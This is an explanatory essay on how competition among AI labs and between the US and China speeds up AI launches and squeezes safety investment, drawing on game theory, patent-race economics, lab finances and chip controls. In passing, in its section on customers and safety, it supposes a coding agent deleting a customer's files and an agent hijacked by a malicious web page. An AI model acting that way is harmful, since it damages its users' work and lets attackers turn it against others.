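# How competition among states and firms speeds up the commercial and military use of AI, and what it does to safety investment

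## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states speed up work on artificial intelligence because they expect to lose something if a rival succeeds first. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), compete for customers, capital and staff. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for economic strength and military advantage. The two contests overlap because governments buy from the companies, regulate them and count on them to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

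*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists racing among the "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers worse, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to put a system into use before testing it properly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes a military arms race from a corporate race. The competitors' aims also matter, because the word "race" covers competition for a market, pursuit of a technical goal and a build-up of weapons, and these work differently.

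### Markets, milestones and weapons

The most ordinary case is competition for a market, in which companies commercialise AI by turning models into products and services and selling them. Plenty of firms come second to a market and do well, so whether this competition becomes a race depends on how much of the prize goes to whoever arrives early. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a range of cases, from a lottery in which speed earns nothing to a contest in which the first lab to arrive takes everything. In between, arriving first helps but doesn't settle the outcome, for instance because customers can switch to a later model. In Gan's worked example of this intermediate case, three labs that are level each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and a one-year lead over both rivals raises a lab's chance to 55%.

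A competition to reach a technical goal has a finish line, or at least the competitors believe it does. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, the stage beyond it, would far surpass people. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat AGI as a single milestone that one country reaches before the other. The winner might gain new markets, influence over technical standards and military advantage. They concede that this picture could be wrong. If the loser can easily learn from the winner's work (fast following), coming second may be nearly as good as coming first, or better, which would remove much of the reason to hurry.

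"Arms race" has a narrower and fairly exact meaning. Michael Wallace defined it in 1979 as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. He put the historical norm at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied this test and concluded that there was no AI arms race. Scharre used an estimate of $5 billion for US defence spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of the defence budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon.

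Those figures are six years old and can't settle what is true in 2026, but the distinction between an arms race and a technology race has held up better. A country can fall badly behind in a technology race even when there is no arms race. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7% in Russia, which did not. Military power shifted towards the countries that had industrialised.

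### How large the two contests are

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after such investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of last year to minus $45.2 billion in the same quarter this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Financial Times. These figures don't measure the race to AGI directly, because the same data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. Growth of 84% would exceed Wallace's threshold several times over, but the money is private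 and most of it buys no weapons.

Government effort is harder to measure. Earlier arms races could be tracked by counting battleships, missiles and bombs, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, but AI has no such unit. Statements of intent are easier to find. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that recommendation as part of an American story about a race, and doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all.

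### Why rivals go faster than they would choose together

The argument that races produce too much speed assumes only that a single competitor can win the prize and that arriving earlier improves the chance of winning it. Suppose three labs are level, and one finds a way to gain a month. Its chance of winning rises, and the combined chance of the other two falls by the same amount. So the others spend more to win the month back. If they succeed, each lab again has a one-in-three chance, but each has used up a month that it could have spent on something else. If the three could sign a binding contract, they would still hurry somewhat, because everyone likes to have profits sooner, but they would not pay for speed whose only use is to get ahead of one another.

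*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, cites economic work in which more competition raises innovation up to a point, then lowers it. The pressure to hurry is greatest among close rivals. A lab has little to gain from hurrying if it is so far ahead that a month makes no difference, or too far behind to catch up.

If a hurried lab causes a catastrophe, its competitors and people outside the industry suffer too. The hazard externality is the part of the disaster risk that a developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer doesn't take into account. For example, a lab that launches a risky model a month early keeps all the extra sales, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the lab.

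Gan puts illustrative numbers on both forces by calculating how much a month of delay must reduce danger before a lab will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe summed over the whole period of development.

- Under a common rule, a limit that binds every lab at once, the labs accept another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25% (that is, by 0.0025). This just makes up for receiving their money a month later.
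- A lab that decides alone, with two rivals, counts only a third of the hazard. The month now has to save three times as much, 0.75%.
- The lab also loses ground in the contest while it waits. That adds another 7.5%, and the requirement comes to about 8.3%.

A month of delay that would be well worth it if every lab took it can look like a bad choice to each lab separately. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, then fitted the strength of the contest to match, so the size of the gap between the collective and individual value of delay is not a real-world estimate. His calculations also count only the labs' own potential losses and leave out the additional losses to the public.

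### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People who think restraint is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Two countries might both prefer that they each develop AI slowly and carefully, and still both speed up.

An assurance game looks similar from the outside but has a different remedy. In this game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. For example, two labs might both want to delay a dangerous model but launch it anyway because each thinks the other is about to.

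Abraham and colleagues give a condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Each of two countries picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other a smaller benefit *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for catastrophe, misuse or war. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which the RAND study calls a coordination game.

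An example with invented numbers illustrates the switch. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter, accelerating alone is worth an extra 20 before costs. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 30.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country races, the rival is careful | 70 | 50 |
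| This country is careful, the rival races | 30 | 10 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by racing than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (70 to 60) or racing (50 to 30). Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. When the cost is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (60 to 50), but one that doesn't trust its rival still races (30 to 10).

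In both columns, a country's best response to a rival that races is to race too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to expose both to the full harm, so holding back alone makes neither country safer. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model. If two racing countries were much more dangerous than one, holding back alone could make sense.

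Much of the disagreement over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* denies, depends on how large the danger is relative to the prize, and on how large decision-makers believe it is. The size of the danger matters similarly between companies. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model of two firms in which racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is unstable when the danger is low. The reverse is true when the danger is high, and either can last in between. Fudenberg and Koh call this restraint "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

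### The security dilemma

States also have a reason to match each other even when there is no prize for winning. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened and respond in kind. For example, if one state lets machines return fire faster than a person can decide, its neighbours have reason to do the same, and all of them end up with less control over how a war begins.

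Scharre thinks this describes military AI far better than "arms race" does. He also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The problem is how the rival reacts. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped lead Germany to take up chemical weapons, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage.

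Abraham and colleagues explain that the dilemma is sharpest when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI poses this problem because a government can use it to strengthen its own computer networks or to break into someone else's, and a rival who sees only the data centre cannot know which.

### Safety investment, and why delay is the part most at risk

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to make a system less likely to cause harm. Developers test systems for dangerous abilities and faults before launch. They also do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people mean to give them, and security work to keep outsiders from stealing a model or taking control of it. Delaying a launch so that testers and researchers can finish is also a safety investment.

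All of these take resources that the developer could use to win. A lab can use a chip to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, but only one at a time. Competition doesn't put equal pressure on every kind of safety work, though. Companies have commercial reasons to fix many faults, because customers dislike products that fail them. A company with plenty of cash can also hire more testers without falling behind. The most vulnerable safety measures are those that no customer pays for, especially waiting.

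Developers in a race compete over time, so one that waits a month gives that month to its rivals. The loss is immediate and visible to everybody in the industry, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might not have happened anyway. A larger budget cannot fully replace the time lost by racing, since some problems appear only after people have worked with a system for a while. Rendall and colleagues therefore distinguish between the resources that a race diverts from safety research and the time that it takes away from the world's work on alignment.

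Scharre gives an example from military aircraft. In April 2000, a V-22 Osprey, which tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane, crashed and killed 19 US servicemembers. The US Government Accountability Office found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the airflow problem that caused the crash. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Because the pressure came from a deadline rather than a competitor, the case is evidence about haste and only indirectly about rivalry.

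## Why do AI companies launch sooner than they would without rivals?

Without competitors, an AI company could keep improving a model until further work was no longer worth the delay, because its customers would still be there a month later. If it has close rivals, waiting that month may mean losing much of the reward for being first, or falling short of the growth that its investors expect and that it needs to pay for its data centres. Its researchers may also leave for a faster lab, and a cheaper imitation may appear before the company has earned much from the original.

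### Patent races

Economists worked out the basic logic around 1980, for firms competing to patent an invention. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered identical firms that each pay for research at the outset. Spending more makes an early discovery likelier but never certain, and whoever gets there first takes the whole prize. Before research costs, a firm's place in the race is worth

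*P* × *h* / (*a* + *h* + *r*)

where *P* is the value of the prize on the day somebody wins it, *h* is the firm's own rate of progress, *a* is the combined rate of its rivals, and *r* is the interest rate, which makes later money worth less. A firm with an *h* of 0.5 a year needs two years on average.

Suppose three labs each have an *h* of 0.5, the prize is $100 billion and the interest rate is 10%. Each lab's place in the race is worth about $31.3 billion. If one lab finds a way to cut its average time from 24 months to 20, the value of its place rises by about $4 billion, to $35.3 billion, and its two rivals lose about $1.8 billion each. The faster lab would therefore be willing to spend $3 billion on the improvement, even though the three labs together gain less than $400 million before that expense, because one of them collects the prize slightly earlier.

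The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one Loury found. Each firm spends more than is best for the firms as a group, and too many firms enter. When another firm joins, each one spends a little less, yet the discovery comes sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. They also found that firms may do research too fast and take on too few projects with uncertain results. A modern equivalent would be every AI lab improving the same kind of model because an unfamiliar approach might delay it by months.

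Later theoretical work is divided on whether competing firms do too much research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that firms overinvest even when they can't keep all the value of what they discover. But in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe a market in which the amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms and is less than society would want. An invention is usually worth more to the public than its inventor can collect, and that extra value offsets some of the waste of racing. For example, if an AI model helps find a cancer drug, patients gain from every month saved. Patent theory alone therefore can't show that AI is moving too fast for the public.

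AI also differs from Loury's race in ways that matter for safety. A patent keeps competitors out for years, whereas a leading AI lab must defend its lead immediately. The runner-up in AI can still sell a great deal. Loury's firms can speed up only by spending more, while an AI company can also gain a few weeks by testing a finished model less. The waste in a patent race is mostly duplicated research, which doesn't hurt anyone outside the industry.

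### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

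The safety team at a lab whose new model would lead for those seven weeks might ask for another four weeks of testing. If the lab agrees and the next rival keeps to its own date, the model will lead for only three weeks, 57% less. If every rival also delayed its next model by four weeks, the lead would still last seven.

The example probably overstates what most companies lose, for two reasons. First, the median is for models rather than companies, and a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.9, on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, seven weeks later. Second, the margins are often tiny. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.6 and 155.9, a difference far too small for the index to measure reliably.

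A company can evidently thrive in second place if it is close behind and good at something businesses want, such as writing code. OpenAI's best generally available model outscored Anthropic's throughout the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion to about $11.6 billion that quarter, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026).

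Revenue falls quickly for labs further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, though this gap is only one reason those firms earn less. A lab seems to lose more commercially by dropping out of the leading group than by coming second within it. Holding back one model for four weeks would rarely cause a lab to drop out, but doing so with model after model might.

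### Paying for the data centres

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of the pressure to grow, because the company published them to list its shares in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that it took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its net loss of $104 billion for those nine months comes mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the operating result is more informative. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit in the second quarter.

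Computing takes most of the money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter, or about 59 cents for every dollar of revenue, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, which works out to more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can't pay those bills from sales unless sales keep growing.

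Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue. If holding back a model had delayed all of the company's growth by four weeks, it would have taken in about $1.9 billion less that quarter, by a rough calculation. The true loss would almost certainly be smaller, because existing models would keep selling and some of the growth comes from customers who are still finding uses for them.

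Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected another $79.4 billion from selling shares. Together these would cover the next year's computing commitments three times over. Delaying a launch by four weeks would not bankrupt the company, so the spending affects launch dates mainly through the growth that managers have promised and planned for. A smaller lab with the same ambitions and less cash would be far less able to delay.

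### Investors, staff and imitators

Labs also compete for capital. When Anthropic filed its first listing papers in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two such large offerings at once, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Investors had become more sceptical by the autumn, and some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, while Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from the same markets. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

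A company preparing such a sale has a reason to show recent growth and a competitive model when investors decide. Outside shareholders' power to then push it to launch faster depends on who controls the votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust charged with protecting the company's public mission elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might value the shares less for that reason.

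On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The voting structure makes the promise more believable, because outside shareholders can't vote the founders out. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff.

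Staff matter because a small number of people can build a frontier model, and those people can change employers. They hold shares whose value depends on the company's prospects, so a lab that looks slow has to offer more to keep them. Each departure probably also costs a lab more than it used to. At Anthropic, for example, revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. But competition for staff affects launch dates indirectly, and it can also delay them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and a lab known for recklessness may lose the researchers who care most about safety.

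Imitators shorten the time in which a leader can charge a high price. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Several hosting companies can then offer the same model and undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of the computing. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, compared with three months in their October 2025 measurement. A closed model that launches a month late therefore loses perhaps a quarter of the time before an open model matches it. Epoch AI estimates that the gap is longer for some skills, such as six to seven months in cybersecurity.

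Leading companies even earn money from being copied. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. Fast copying weakens the case for hurrying, but it also gives the leader a reason to start on the next model as soon as the last one is on sale.

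### From trigger to response

A company can face pressure to hurry without hurrying, so when judging whether a particular company did, it helps to know what it was planning before its rival acted.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of whether rivals bring launches forward, because Google's competition changed much more in the months after ChatGPT appeared than its technology or the technology's known faults did. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because its chatbots made things up and the company had a reputation to protect. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and quickly attracted millions of users. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, with an advertisement that contained a false claim about the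 James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value on the day the error became widely known. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is less clear. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning problems and cost far less to use. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". His statement is evidence that a rival's launch can change a company's plans. OpenAI's launch of o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, is weaker evidence, because Altman had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

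By 2026 launches came so close together that it was hard to tell which company was responding to which. After the same-day releases in February, four notable models came out within nine days in April: Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot on the 20th, GPT-5.5 on the 23rd and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 24th. Launches clustered again in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th.

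Clusters like these are consistent with companies timing their launches against each other, but they would also happen by chance because several companies launch so often. OpenAI alone released four main models between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, about one every five or six weeks. Launch dates have also become a less reliable sign of haste, since both OpenAI and Google at first limited their September models to a small group of customers. Google's conduct in 2023 remains much stronger evidence that rivalry speeds up launches than the clusters of 2026.

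### Do customers reward safety?

One can also argue that competition should make AI safer, much as it has made many consumer goods safer. Customers dislike unreliable products and investors know it, so a company that cuts corners may lose more than it gains. The fall in Alphabet's shares over one wrong answer about a telescope supports this argument.

Rivalry pushed two large carmakers, Ford and General Motors, towards safety for a few months in the mid-1950s. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that one in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. This differs from the standard account, in which hardly anyone paid for the belts Ford offered in 1956 and the industry learned that safety doesn't sell. Ford had set aside a third of an advertising budget of nearly $22 million to promote safety, and a survey a month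 after the launch found that almost 60% of car owners understood what the new features were for. General Motors, which had said that it wouldn't offer belts, was selling them as an option by late autumn 1955.

Ford dropped the campaign, and Ronan thinks its retreat delayed action on car safety for almost a decade. Six in seven buyers had declined the belts despite Ford's efforts. People who had belts often didn't use them either. Nash Motors fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 were in use. Even after belts became standard equipment in the mid-1960s, most Americans refused to wear them, according to *Buckling Up*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. Some customers will pay for safety, particularly when a company explains it to them, but too few did for Ford to continue the campaign.

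Buyers who did want protection couldn't easily tell whether they were getting it. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, which a buyer could not have discovered by looking. AI customers have the same difficulty with a model's hidden faults, and they have less time to learn of them. If a fault takes six months to appear, the model will probably have lost its lead long before then, and the company may have replaced it twice.

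Still, businesses do notice some kinds of safety. A law firm will complain if its AI system invents court cases, and a software company will change supplier if a coding agent deletes its files. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, reported that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought it at least $100,000 over 12 months. Those customers may have been rewarding safety or may simply have liked Claude's code, and the sales figures don't show which.

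Seat belts were an easy product for a market to get right because they protect the people who buy them. Much of the danger from AI is a hazard externality, which means it falls on people other than the buyer. A customer who uses a model to design a weapon or break into another company's network is getting what they wanted from it. The victims may not be the developer's customers, in which case they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Some precautions protect both customers and other people. For example, defending an AI agent against hijacking by a malicious web page keeps the customer's data safe and also stops the agent from attacking others. But companies have much weaker commercial reasons to look for dangers that don't affect their customers.

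Courts could change this by making developers pay for the damage, but only up to what developers and their insurers can afford. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Victims would bear any loss beyond what developers and insurers could pay, even if customers had chosen carefully.

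## Are the United States and China racing, and for what?

American officials describe AI as a race their country must win against China. China's leaders have pressed their own companies to catch up because they believe that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to block China's rise. So each government is reacting to the other, but it is harder to say whether they want the same thing. If China is mostly trying to get useful AI into factories and offices, the American case for hurrying towards AGI is weaker.

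### The American plan to win

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the fullest statement of American policy, compares the contest with the space race. In its preface, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

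Much of the plan is about removing rules. The White House told federal agencies to find and revise or repeal regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI are to consider how strictly a state regulates it, and to limit funding where the state's laws might make the money less effective. The plan also orders a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under President Biden, to see whether they unduly burden AI innovation. But the plan also covers safety, with chapters on making AI systems easier to understand and control, on testing them, and on biosecurity.

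US officials used China as a reason not to slow AI development throughout 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Clips of both remarks were played on a Brookings podcast (2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

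The White House has still intervened when a danger looked immediate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the administration set up what amounts to informal pre-approval for frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that this became awkward in June. While officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open model that drew comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

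### Controls on chips

The United States also tries to slow China down. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which Chinese companies can design but can't make in sufficient quality or quantity. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have stopped ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. Since October 2022, American rules have barred companies such as Nvidia from selling China their best AI chips. In December 2024, the US government extended the restrictions to the very fast memory those chips use.

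The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also publishes on AI risk. But it has only about 16 times as much available to use, because Chinese companies still obtain American chips. By the end of 2027, those chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

Chinese companies buy some of their Nvidia chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Other chips come from smugglers, who in one case replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Companies get the most access by renting, because American rules don't stop a Chinese company from using Nvidia's best chips in a data centre abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers who had rented about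 300 servers in Malaysia flew there with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data.

Enforcement can close some of these gaps. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

The controls also give China a reason to make what it can't buy. According to Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI*, a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began producing the country's first home-grown immersion lithography machines in late July 2026, which are one level below ASML's best. The machines have not yet been shown to be precise and reliable enough for commercial factories. This part of the rivalry looks much like a security dilemma, in which the United States restricts chips because it fears what China might do with AI, and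 China responds to the threat of restrictions by investing in its own chips.

### How Beijing came to hurry

In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it first responded to ChatGPT with regulation. Officials worried that the technology could spread ideas beyond their control. They restricted deepfakes and required companies to censor both users' questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. At one point each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before offering a model to the public.

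As American models improved, the government became more afraid of missing out. By early 2024 many Chinese companies were relying on Llama, a model that Meta gave away, and Washington had just tightened its chip controls. That spring, one leading Chinese AI company took calls from ten government agencies in a single month, all urging it to act on home-grown models. Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed:

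- Regulators simplified the approval process and let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data.
- More than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing in state-run data centres. Some of these contained restricted American chips that the authorities had bought from resellers.
- Officials built public data sets for training and held roadshows to help start-ups raise money.

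In this case, fear of a rival clearly led a government to relax its checks on AI. But much of the checking was for politically unwelcome speech, so the episode is weaker evidence of how willing Beijing would be to accept a greater risk of catastrophe.

DeepSeek built R1, China's breakthrough model, without much official help, relying largely on money from its founder's hedge fund. The government became more enthusiastic afterwards. A month after R1 came out, President Xi Jinping called in DeepSeek's founder and other technology executives and told them to concentrate on AI. The authorities now want to connect hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives the central government control over where companies build data centres, according to *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026).

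China's main national policy on using AI, "AI Plus", sets targets for adoption but no date for AGI. The policy, issued by the State Council in August 2025, calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Beijing also promotes its AI abroad. In July 2026, Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new international AI organisation based in the city. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organisation as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. Xi also said in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

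China's government may not leave the country's best models open to everyone. Reuters reported that month that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that a later proposal for export controls showed that Beijing could cut off the supply if it chose.

### The smartest model or the most widely used?

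Some China specialists think the two countries have different goals. Chinese companies "aren't trying to build AGI," Selina Xu said on the podcast Your Undivided Attention; she thinks they are trying to make a profit. She and Matt Sheehan, another China specialist, also point to how Beijing uses its scarce chips. They argue that a government that had a few million leading chips and wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI would put them all in one place, and probably wouldn't tell local officials across the country to deploy AI.

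Spending also suggests that China is not seriously trying to reach superintelligence first. If it were, one would expect it to spend more than a small fraction of what the United States spends. Semafor reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that China's top technology firms would invest more than $70 billion in infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $490 billion in the United States. The American figure has turned out to be far too low, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now expect to spend over $720 billion.

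But China might be concentrating on adoption out of necessity, and Choyleva attributes the emphasis partly to the shortage of chips. She also thinks that frontier progress and wide use reinforce each other. Models are used more widely as they become more capable and cheaper. On one firm's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost three cents per test, compared with $3.16 for Claude Fable 5. Chinese companies might well pursue the frontier harder if the chip shortage eased, and some are already pursuing it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

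The United States also wants AI to be widely used. In the Action Plan, the White House called slow adoption the main obstacle to getting the benefits of AI, ahead of any lack of models. It also wanted American open models to become global standards. Both governments want powerful systems and wide use, but the United States leans towards powerful systems and China towards wide use.

The difference in emphasis matters because it affects how much a country gains by hurrying. A country that expects AGI to bring it a permanent advantage has a strong reason to save every month it can. Getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms takes years, and a country that starts a few months late can still do it well. In the RAND model's terms, the gap between coming first (*A*) and coming second (*B*) is smaller for adoption than for AGI, so a country gains less by cutting safety work to get there sooner.

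### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually measure the American lead in months, by finding how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model. If the best Chinese model in June matches an American model from the previous December, China is six months behind.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data that end in December 2025. The score for a single model can be quite uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with an uncertainty range from 139.8, barely above the score of DeepSeek's first R1, to 153.2, above that of OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

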